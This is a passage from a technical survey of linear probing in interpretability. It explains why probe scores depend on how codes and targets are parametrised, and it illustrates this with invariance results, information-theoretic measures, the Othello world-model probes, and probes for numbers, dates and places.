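This defence requires the scale of the codes to mean something, and in parts of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) it does not. An attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from other tokens by taking dot products. Multiplying all the queries by ten and dividing all the keys by ten leaves the dot products and the network's output unchanged. Yao and colleagues note that a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the queries. (Many models also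 rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which reduces this freedom but does not remove it.) A ridge probe on the keys can therefore score differently on two networks that compute the same function in the same way.

Someone could reply that the scales of the keys are facts about the particular network that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who draws a more general conclusion to show that the measurement is stable across training runs.

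### Changing the target

Measuring a width in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the errors and the deviations from the mean by the same factor, so R² stays the same. Adding a constant to the target also leaves R² unchanged.

A nonlinear change is different. Suppose the only code is a standard normal variable z and the target is e^(sz), as when a network encodes the logarithm of a width and the researcher probes for the width itself. Three standard facts about the normal distribution give the score:

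- The average of e^(sz) is e^(s²/2).
- The covariance of z and e^(sz) is s·e^(s²/2).
- The variance of e^(sz) is e^(s²)(e^(s²) − 1).

With a single code, R² is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so

R² = s²e^(s²) / [e^(s²)(e^(s²) − 1)] = s² / (e^(s²) − 1)

This is the same formula as in the earlier reverse case, where the code is w and the factor is log w. R² is 0.58 at s = 1 and 0.07 at s = 2, although z determines the target exactly.

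With one code, a continuous invertible change to the target cannot reduce R² to 0, because such a function always rises or always falls and so keeps some correlation with z. R² can reach 0 if the new target discards information. For a standard normal z, the covariance of z and z² is the average of z³, which is 0, so a linear probe for z² has an R² of 0. Suppose z is the rescaled logarithm of a rectangle's aspect ratio, and the typical rectangle is a square. Then z² measures how far a rectangle is from square, whether it is wide or tall, and a linear probe for it can have an R² of 0 even if the network encodes shape perfectly.

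Labels based on a threshold are more robust to the choice of variables. A rectangle is wider than the median exactly when its log width is above the median log width, so the label is the same in both descriptions. A linear classifier on z always predicts this label correctly, even at s = 2, where the R² for width is 0.07. However, accuracy doesn't measure the size of errors.

A target with several parts can also be rotated. Suppose t₁ and t₂ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and linear probes predict them with R² values of 0.9 and 0.1. The errors e₁ and e₂ are also uncorrelated. Now describe the same target by

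u = (t₁ + t₂)/√2

v = (t₁ − t₂)/√2

The best linear prediction of a sum is the sum of the best linear predictions, so the error for u is (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Its variance is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. The error for v has the same variance, so both R² values are now 0.5. If t₁ and t₂ are the rescaled logs of width and height, the first pair of scores suggests that the network encodes width well and hardly encodes height, while the second pair suggests that it encodes area and aspect ratio equally well.

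The average R² is 0.5 in both descriptions only because log width and log height have the same variance. If log width has twice the standard deviation of log height and their R² values are still 0.9 and 0.1, area and ratio both have an R² of 0.74.

To avoid this, a researcher can decorrelate the parts of the target and rescale them to variance 1 before averaging their R² values. The average then equals the mean squared canonical correlation from CCA, which is the same under every invertible affine change to the codes or to the target. In the example, the squared canonical correlations are 0.9 and 0.1, the R² values of the best-decoded and worst-decoded combinations of t₁ and t₂. Reporting both would show that the network encodes one combination much better than the other. Both values can still change if someone replaces width with its logarithm.

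### Networks with identical outputs

Affine invariance is valuable only if affine maps are the right changes to ignore. Lee and Kondor argue that they are, using the two models described in the first section, which give identical output scores on every input. Any property that can be read from one model's behaviour can therefore be read from the other's. Lee and Kondor conclude that an ideal probe on one model should have a counterpart on the other.

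Suppose both models have d codes in the last layer. Let γ(x) and γ*(x) be their codes for input x, and let Λ and Λ* be the matrices that turn the codes into scores. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The scores are equal, Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x), for every input x.
- The first model's codes span all d dimensions.
- Both matrices have rank d, so neither readout ignores any direction.

To prove it, choose d outputs whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. The assumptions imply that the corresponding rows of Λ* are independent too. These rows form two invertible square matrices, V and V*, with V*γ*(x) = Vγ(x). Therefore γ*(x) = (V*)⁻¹Vγ(x), and the matrix (V*)⁻¹V is the same for every input.

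Without the third assumption, a readout could ignore one of the codes, which could then contain anything. The theorem also does not cover models whose last layers have different widths.

Lee and Kondor prove a version for models that agree only approximately. If the mean squared difference between the models' scores is at most ε², a linear map takes one model's codes to within a mean squared distance of ε²/σ² of the other's, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix (the least it stretches any direction). With ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.01, but with σ = 0.01 it is 100, which is probably useless. Two models can therefore give almost identical scores while their codes differ widely in directions that hardly affect the output.

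The theorem is only about the representation. Lee and Kondor deliberately leave the target abstract, so their argument applies equally to a probe for width and a probe for log width and gives no reason to prefer either.

The theorem applies only to the last layer because it depends on the linear readout that follows. After an earlier layer, the next operation may be nonlinear. If it replaces negative codes with zero, for example, mixing the codes beforehand usually changes the result in a way that later layers cannot undo. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the relevant changes in deeper parts of a network may not be affine. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that experiments usually find the clearest linear decodability in the middle layers, which proofs about the last layer do not cover. Why this happens is still an open question.

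In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give a different reason to expect linear structure throughout a transformer. Attention heads pass on information from other tokens through linear maps, and the output layer is linear too. Saurez et al. prove that any feature read through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same for every input. This follows almost directly from the assumption that a linear map can read the feature.

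Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output layer to divide numbers modulo 97. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same codes reached about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too. This suggests that a linear readout makes linearly decodable codes more likely, though the evidence is from one small task. Transformers also contain nonlinear blocks, so later layers can use information that a linear probe misses.

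### Which probes are stable under affine changes

Lee and Kondor then ask which other kinds of probe keep their best score under every affine change to the codes. They consider families with three properties:

- Every probe is a continuous function of the codes.
- The family consists of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions.
- If we apply an invertible affine map to the codes and then a probe from the family, the combined function is also in the family.

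They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, each such family consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares of codes and products of two codes.

A single code z shows why other functions fail. If a family contains e^z, rescaling the code adds e^(2z), e^(3z) and so on, and linear combinations of a finite list of functions can't produce all of these. Similarly, if the family contains |z|, shifting the code adds |z − 1|, |z − 2| and so on, which are linearly independent. Shifting z² by 1, however, gives z² + 2z + 1, which is a linear combination of z², z and 1.

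Lee and Kondor tested the result on a target made of products of 64 codes. They fitted a degree-2 probe, changed the coordinates with 20 random affine maps, and rewrote the probe to match each one. The rewritten probes made the same predictions as the original, up to rounding error. A probe restricted to 50 products chosen in the original coordinates had an average R² of −18.3 after the change, far worse than predicting the mean.

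Higher-degree polynomial probes also make the score depend less on how the target is described. If width and height are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the codes equal them, a linear probe for area has an R² of 6/7 ≈ 0.86. A degree-2 probe has an R² of 1, because area is the product of the two codes. Aspect ratio is not a polynomial in width and height, so no polynomial probe of finite degree predicts it exactly.

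In another of Lee and Kondor's tests, 64 codes held two hidden bits, and the target was whether the bits were equal. Linear probes scored 50%, which is chance, and degree-2 probes scored 100%. The gap was smaller for grammar. In three small language models, Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on features of single words, such as whether a noun is singular, and used the probes' outputs to predict whether a subject and a verb agree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear combination of these outputs scored between 0.73 and 0.76. Adding a product of two linear functions raised the score to between 0.90 and 0.96.

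However, a full degree-2 probe on 4,096 codes has about 8.4 million coefficients per target, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe.

The theorem's second condition excludes many common probes, so the theorem does not show that every probe outside its classification depends on the coordinates. A neural network of fixed size fails the condition because it is not a weighted sum from a fixed list of functions. But if its first layer has no penalty, that layer can compensate for any affine change to the codes, so the network's best possible score stays the same. The product probe that Lee and Kondor used for grammar also fails the condition, because the sum of two such probes generally needs two products. The classification is best read as a list of the simplest stable families.

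### Freedom to use any coordinates

Some interpretability researchers hold that an account of a network's internals should be invariant under any invertible change of coordinates, not just affine ones. If the codes c feed into a next layer f, we can replace c with g(c) for any invertible g, and replace f with a function that undoes g and then applies f. The network's output stays the same for every input, so the choice between c and g(c) looks like a matter of description.

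Few properties stay the same under such a broad class of changes. Suppose the codes are width and height, and the next layer computes only the area. In any coordinates, the layer keeps one of the two dimensions and discards the other. For small changes to a typical input, the number of dimensions kept is the only property that stays the same. Over the whole range of inputs, the groups of inputs that give the same output also stay the same. Here, each group contains all rectangles of a given area. Linear decodability can change, and so can sparsity (having few non-zero connections), because with enough freedom one can always find coordinates that make a layer sparse.

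One reply is that the architecture determines preferred axes, since many networks apply a nonlinear function to each code separately. This answers the objection about rotations but not the broader one about curved changes of coordinates, after which the next layer may no longer act on each code separately.

Another reply allows only changes of variables that preserve the network's architecture. In ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, the only such changes for almost all settings of the weights are reordering and rescaling the units. The exceptions are networks with redundant parts, and training may push real networks towards such redundancy.

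A third option is to take the preferred coordinates from the data. The pixels in an image, for instance, are arranged so that related ones are next to each other, and some networks preserve this arrangement from layer to layer. But this uses structure the researcher already knew about, when the aim was to discover what the network had learned.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is fully coordinate-free, because it stays the same under every invertible change to the codes or the target. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that it is the natural quantity for probes to estimate. The entropy of the labels minus a probe's average log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

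This leads to an awkward result. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical label and BERT(S) the vectors that the language model BERT computes for the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences get the same vectors, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences (they ignore rounding). BERT then has an inverse. Processing data cannot add information, so

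I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. The same holds for any other invertible encoder, including one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

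Linear decodability can change even when mutual information does not, as the rectangle example shows. Let x and y be the logs of width and height, independent and rescaled to standard normal variables. We plot each rectangle as a point (x, y) and rotate it around the origin by r² radians, where r is its distance from the origin. Points further out rotate further, so the plane twists into a spiral. The twist is invertible, so no information is lost, and the new codes have the same joint distribution as the old ones. But the linear R² for x and for y falls from 1 to 0.04.

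In practice, estimates of mutual information depend on the form of the representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, on predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT's vectors determine which word they belong to, so in theory they cannot contain less information than fastText's. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, where the labels have about 3 bits of uncertainty, it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and they recommend that later work define "ease of extraction" more precisely.

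### Usable information

Xu and colleagues had proposed one such definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They were partly motivated by cryptography. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Their measure therefore requires the researcher to choose a class V of allowed predictors:

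1. Find the predictor in V with the lowest average log loss when it sees the representation. This loss is H_V(T | R), where T is the target and R the representation.
2. Do the same for predictors that see no input. This loss is H_V(T).
3. The usable information is the difference, I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If V is smaller, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. A network can therefore make information more usable from one layer to the next, even though its total information about the target cannot grow. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear code can hold a lot of information but little that is usable. The spiral is an example if V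 contains only linear predictors.

R² is a special case. Let V contain normal distributions with variance ½, centred on a linear function of the codes. The log loss is then the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so

I_V(R → T) = variance of T − mean squared error = R² × variance of T

For a target with variance 1, usable information is exactly the linear R².

Usable information also explains the pattern in the earlier results, because the choice of V determines which codes count as equivalent. If a change of coordinates and its inverse both turn every predictor in V into another predictor in V, usable information stays the same, by the argument given at the start for linear probes. With linear predictors, it is invariant under all invertible affine maps. Limiting the sum of their squared weights reduces these maps to rotations, reflections and shifts,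 while allowing every predictor extends them to all invertible maps.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) resolves the dilemma by limiting the data instead of the predictors. It measures how much information a learner with a given amount of data can extract from a representation. Processing can add information under this measure too.

No choice of V is neutral, but there can be good reasons for a particular choice. A linear class suits the last layer because the network itself applies a linear map next. A test of whether a representation leaks private data should allow much stronger predictors, because an attacker would use them.

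The choice of V must also settle how the target is written. Suppose one researcher probes for log width and assumes normally distributed errors, while another probes for width and assumes that the logarithm of width has normally distributed errors. They find the same usable information, because the change of scale adds the same amount to H_V(T) and H_V(T | R). If the second researcher instead assumes normal errors in width itself, their results can differ, because the first treats a 10% error as equally bad for every rectangle, while the second treats a 10-centimetre error that way.

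## One network probed with two encodings: Othello, numbers and dates

Two groups of researchers probed the same Othello-playing network for the state of the board and disagreed about whether it stores the board linearly. One group labelled each disc by its colour, and the other by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The same problem arises when probing language models for numbers, dates and places, because each can be encoded as a target in several ways.

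### The first Othello probes

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour several times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 512 codes per layer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, without the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorised games do not explain this, because a second network had an error rate of 0.02% even though its training data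 left out all games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. They used linear probes and small two-layer neural networks, and ran both on a network with random weights as a control. The table shows the range of accuracies over the eight layers, calculated from their error rates.

| Probe for colour | Random weights | Trained network |
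|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71.1–73.3% | 76.9–79.6% |
| Two-layer | 73.6–74.6% | 88.7–98.3% |

Training the network improved the linear probes by only a few points but made the two-layer probes almost perfect. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Changing the labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels: *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is. At the best layer for each probe, the accuracies were:

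- 75.0% for a linear probe with colour labels;
- 98.7% for a two-layer probe with colour labels;
- 99.6% for a linear probe with mine/yours labels.

The low end of the 62–75% range in the survey by Lee and colleagues comes from the codes at the first layer's input, which describe only the latest move and its place in the sequence. From the first layer onwards, the figure is between 74% and 75%.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same contrast in a network they trained separately. Their linear probes were 74.9–75.8% accurate for colour and 90.8–99.5% for mine/yours.

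### Why the linear colour probe fails

We can write the labels of an occupied square as signs. Let s be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then m = sp is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

| Disc | Player to move | s | p | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
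| White | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that each player is equally often to move, and that p is independent of s. The average of p is then 0, and so is the average of m. The covariance of m and s is therefore the average of their product:

ms = s²p = p

This average is 0, so m and s are uncorrelated. Since p is also uncorrelated with s, a linear regression for colour on both m and p gives each a weight of 0 and has an R² of 0. However, the product of the two codes determines the colour exactly:

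mp = sp² = s

A degree-2 probe, which can multiply codes, can therefore read colour from a representation that is linear in m and p. Two linear probes would also work, one for black's turns and one for white's, because s equals m on black's turns and −m on white's. If the network instead stored s and p linearly, a linear probe would succeed for colour and fail for mine/yours. Going from (s, p) to (m, p) is a non-affine reparametrisation.

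A linear probe could label three of the four rows in the table correctly. But if the rows are equally common, training it with the usual log loss sets both weights to 0, so it can only guess the colour.

The measured 75% is close to what this argument implies, because many squares are empty. After t moves, 60 − t of the 64 squares are empty, or about 47% on average over a game. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and picked disc colours at random would be right about 73% of the time. Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information about which squares are empty, which probably explains why Li and colleagues measured a similar accuracy for such a network. In real games, p is also not quite independent of s, because the player who has just moved has flipped some discs to their own colour. This gives a linear probe a little information about disc colour.

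Hazineh and colleagues point out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. A network that stores mine/yours can use the same computation for both players. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this looks obvious only in hindsight. They also give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

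### Editing the board inside the network

To check whether the network uses the board state, Li and colleagues changed its activations mid-game until the two-layer probe gave a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. An error was either an illegal move among the top predictions or a legal move missing from them. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

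Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the codes at each layer.

| Average errors per position | Flipping a disc | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Edit through the two-layer colour probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The low error rates alone are not evidence for one set of labels over the other. In any position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc's colour also changes whose disc it is, and both methods are meant to produce the same altered board. The stronger evidence for mine/yours is that the same direction works for both players. If the network stored colour linearly, turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" would require opposite edits on black's and white's turns.

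Even when a linear probe can decode mine/yours, the network may not use it. In the eight-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, edits to this representation worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no visible effect, even though the linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. A single-layer network also had a linear mine/yours representation, but editing it did not change the predicted moves in the expected way.

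The network may use more than the board state to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first got the whole board right. Edits to the board state still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves.

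They also found a linear representation of which discs had just been flipped. Subtracting its direction reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Flips are another way to describe the game, alongside colour and ownership, because they record how the board has changed since the previous move.

### How much do the probes add to a record of who played where?

Anyone who remembers which player placed each disc can often guess its current colour without working out the flips. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how accurate these guesses are. For each square, the baseline uses whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago, but it doesn't compute any flips. Garg then trained new probes on the network released by Li and colleagues.

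| Labels | Placement baseline | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| Mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The linear colour probe does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear colour probe closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, and the linear mine/theirs probe closes 92%.

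These percentages depend on what information the baseline uses. A weaker baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position is right 62% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the nonlinear colour probe closes 72% of the gap and the linear one closes 33%.

Garg's nonlinear colour probe is much less accurate than the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues reported. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, and treats the results as lower bounds. To predict colour, a nonlinear probe has to learn from those examples how to combine ownership with the player to move. The mine/theirs probe needs only a weighted sum, which may be why it was accurate with the same amount of data.

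### Other Othello networks

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every family predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

Yuan and Søgaard then fitted a linear map from one model's representation to another's and measured how well the two matched. For supervised maps on random games, the average cosine similarity was between 0.74 and 0.93, depending on the pair of models. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. However, the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and models with that much training still predicted an illegal move 24–38% of the time on random games. The similarity may partly reflect shared information about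 the move sequence rather than the board.

The comparison also cannot show whether the networks store colour or mine/yours. If one representation is a rotation of another, a linear probe gets the same score on both for any target. Two networks could match perfectly whether both store colour or both store mine/yours.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained an Othello network and probed it with own/enemy/empty labels, but did not compare these with colour labels. They also looked for features that track whether a disc is *stable*, meaning that neither player can flip it again. To find them, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features that tracked stability were most common in layers 2 to 4, but they varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues think these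 features may instead represent simpler properties such as edges and corners.

### Numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale

A language model could represent a number by its size, by the logarithm of its size or by its digits. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) describes how studies from 2025 disagree about this. AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing, Levy and Geva found a separate circular representation for each digit, and Zhu and others (not the Zhu who worked on the wall and floor colours) used linear probes and concluded that the scale was linear.

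Cacioli compared the linear and logarithmic scales by putting 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences, running them through Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measuring the distance between the representations of every pair. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 510, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all of the upper 16 layers of both models, and the same was true for durations and for lengths. At the best layers for numbers in Llama, differences in the logarithm explained 83–88% of the variance in distance, compared with 14–32% for differences in the number itself.

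A linear probe could not have settled the question with these data. Each representation has 4,096 codes, so a probe can fit almost any 26 target values exactly, and Cacioli's probe for the logarithm had an R² of 1 at every layer. Testing on new numbers would help, but a number and its logarithm can still be hard to tell apart. If numbers are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum and a single code equals their logarithm, a linear probe for the number itself has an R² of 0.75. A probe that combines several curved codes can do better. Cacioli similarly argues that a logarithmic curve is straight enough over short ranges for linear probes to succeed.

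*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports how well linear probes predict the base-2 logarithm of a number. R² was above 0.998 when the numbers appeared in both decimal and scientific notation, and 0.51 in a harder setting. These scores show that the logarithm is linearly decodable, but they don't measure how well a linear probe would predict the number itself.

Logarithmic spacing also did not ensure that a model could compare quantities. Both of Cacioli's main models performed at chance when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater. In number comparisons, moving the early layers' representation along the direction for log size had 4.1 times the effect of moving it in random directions. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

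### Digits and circles

A linear probe can predict a number's size moderately well even when the network encodes only the number's digits. Suppose a network places each digit of a three-digit number on its own circle, so that 9 is next to 0, and stores nothing else about the number. A linear probe that predicts one digit from the sine and cosine of its angle has an R² of 0.63. Across the numbers from 000 to 999, the digits are independent and equally common, so a linear probe for the whole number has the same R².

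Cacioli found that the *number* of digits explained 8–15% of the variance in the distances, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm. This comparison does not test for circles. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law scales all fitted poorly, which did not happen.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tests directly for a circle with a *circular probe*, which maps each number's representation linearly onto a plane and predicts the last digit from the angle. In transformers trained only on addition, the probe was 84% accurate when the training numbers had nine digits but 11% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing, when they had three. Whether the last digit is on a circle can therefore depend on the training task, even for networks that have all learned to add.

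Size and digits can also be combined in one shape. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models and recorded the representation at the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier reported that these models arrange numbers on a helix, which moves forward with the size of the number while turning with its digits. Kumar and colleagues compared six shapes:

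- a line;
- a circle;
- a helix;
- a *ribbon*, i.e. a helix whose radius changes with the number;
- a torus, which combines two circles;
- a set of concentric curves.

The ribbon fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases and the torus in 230, according to a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary flexibility. A case is one quantity in one layer of one model, under one way of preprocessing the codes. All six shapes use the ordinary scale of numbers, so the experiment does not test whether a logarithmic version of the ribbon would fit better.

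The quantities in an arithmetic calculation also determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the answer's last digit could succeed by reading the product of the two numbers' last digits. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase, and they classify these shapes as inherited from a related quantity. This included the shape for the last digit of a multiplication answer every time they tested it.

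### Weekdays and months

Numbering the weekdays from 1 to 7 or the months from 1 to 12 creates the same kind of jump as the angle labels. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues as evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a curve. If a network placed the seven days evenly on a circle, a linear probe for the day's number would have an R² of 0.66. For twelve months placed the same way, the R² would be 0.63, close to the 0.61 for a continuous angle.

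Using the sine and cosine as targets avoids this problem, as it does for angles. Treating the days or months as separate categories also avoids it, because a linear classifier can separate any point on a circle from the others.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes can predict where a place is, or when a person lived, from Llama-2's representation of the name. Names often contain clues to the answer, such as a state or borough. Garg therefore tested how well short strings of letters in the name predict the same targets. The table compares these predictions with those of the published probes for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

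| Target | R² from spelling | R² from probe, 7B | R² from probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes for places worldwide and in the US do much better than spelling, so the models probably add knowledge of geography. The scores for New York City give no evidence of this, and probes trained on some boroughs do only slightly better than chance on the other boroughs.

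Both the probes and Garg's baseline use the original coordinates as targets, so their results don't show how the scores would change with other axes. Latitude and longitude are an awkward choice for the whole world because longitude is circular. Suppose a network stored each place exactly as a point on a globe, using three codes for its spatial coordinates. For places spread evenly over the globe, a linear probe would have an R² of 0.99 for latitude but only 0.56 for longitude. If the targets were the three spatial coordinates, R² would be 1 for each. The longitude score should fall less for real places, because few of them are near the jump from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. If longitude instead ran from 0° to 360°, the jump would be at Greenwich and would separate western Europe and West Africa from their neighbours to the east.

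The published probes predict dates in their original units, so a ten-year error counts the same for an ancient ruler as for a modern politician. A researcher could instead use the logarithm of years before the present, which would make errors about recent people count for more. Cacioli compared the two scales for durations from a second to a year, but this comparison does not show which would suit historical dates better.

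## What a high probe score shows

Ownership was easy to read from the Othello network's codes and colour was hard, so the linear probe's score depended on the choice of labels. With a rich enough set of codes, a linear probe could predict the target whichever variables a researcher used to describe it. The score would then hardly depend on that choice, but it would also reveal little about how the network organises its information.

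For example, take a network whose only code is a standard normal variable z, and add powers of z as further codes:

| Codes | R² for z | R² for z² | R² for e^z |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| z, z² | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| z, z², z³ | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| z, z², z³, z⁴ | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

With four codes, the targets z, z² and e^z get almost the same score, so an R² of 1 for z is not evidence that the network represents z rather than one of the other two.

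In the extreme case, a network has a separate feature for every input, equal to 1 for that input and 0 for all others. A linear probe can then reproduce any labels, even random ones, for the inputs it was trained on. That probe fails on new inputs, but linear probes can predict a wide range of targets on new inputs from other networks, even untrained ones.

### The random-features argument

A *random feature* is a function of the input whose parameters someone draws at random, such as cos(ax + b) with random a and b. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt use a standard result about such features to show that a linear probe can succeed on a wide enough random network. The proof has four steps:

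1. Assume that the target equals an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by its own weight. Sufficiently smooth targets have this form. Let B² be the average squared weight, which is larger for less smooth targets.
2. Draw d features at random and use the same weights, divided by d, in a linear probe. The probe's prediction is then a sample average that estimates the full average.
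3. The expected squared error of this estimate is at most K²B²/d, where K is the largest absolute value that any feature can take.
4. For k targets, the expected total error is at most kK²B²/d. It follows that the total error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ).

With k = 2, K = 1, B² = 5, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 features. Replacing a width by its logarithm changes B² and therefore the number of features needed, but a good probe exists for either variable if the random network is wide enough and the widths stay away from zero, where the logarithm is not smooth. The theorem shows only that a good probe exists, and finding it may take more data than a researcher has.

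### Running the regression backwards

Kutluozen and colleagues propose to distinguish a representation organised around the factors from one that merely contains them. Their main measure is reverse R², which comes from a linear regression that predicts every code from the factors:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared errors, summed over all codes) / (squared deviations of the codes from their means, summed over all codes)

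Suppose a network copies two factors into two codes and has 98 other codes that are uncorrelated with the factors. If every code has variance 1, the ordinary ("forward") R² is 1 for both factors, but the reverse R² is 2/100 = 0.02.

A second measure, *spectral concentration*, keeps only as many principal components of the representation as there are factors, rescales each to variance 1 and then computes reverse R². It is high when the highest-variance components are linear functions of the factors.

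They tested both measures in a simulation. They drew two factors uniformly between −1 and 1 and used random cosine functions to convert them into 256 inputs. A two-layer network turned these inputs into codes. Some networks kept their random initial weights, while others learned to output the two factors through a linear readout, with or without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for networks with 1,024 codes. For the last column, they trained the probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out.

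| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forward R² was already close to 1 for random networks with about 100 codes, so above that width only reverse R² could distinguish random networks from trained ones. Spectral concentration became less useful as the networks grew, because its value for random networks rose from 0.16 with 4 codes to 0.71 with 1,024.

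Kutluozen and colleagues expected reverse R² to approach 0 for wide random networks and attribute the plateau at 0.2 to the networks' finite width. However, a linear function of the two factors already accounts for 25% of the variance of the 256 inputs. Random layers may preserve much of that share at any width, which would be a simpler explanation for the plateau.

### Pretrained vision models

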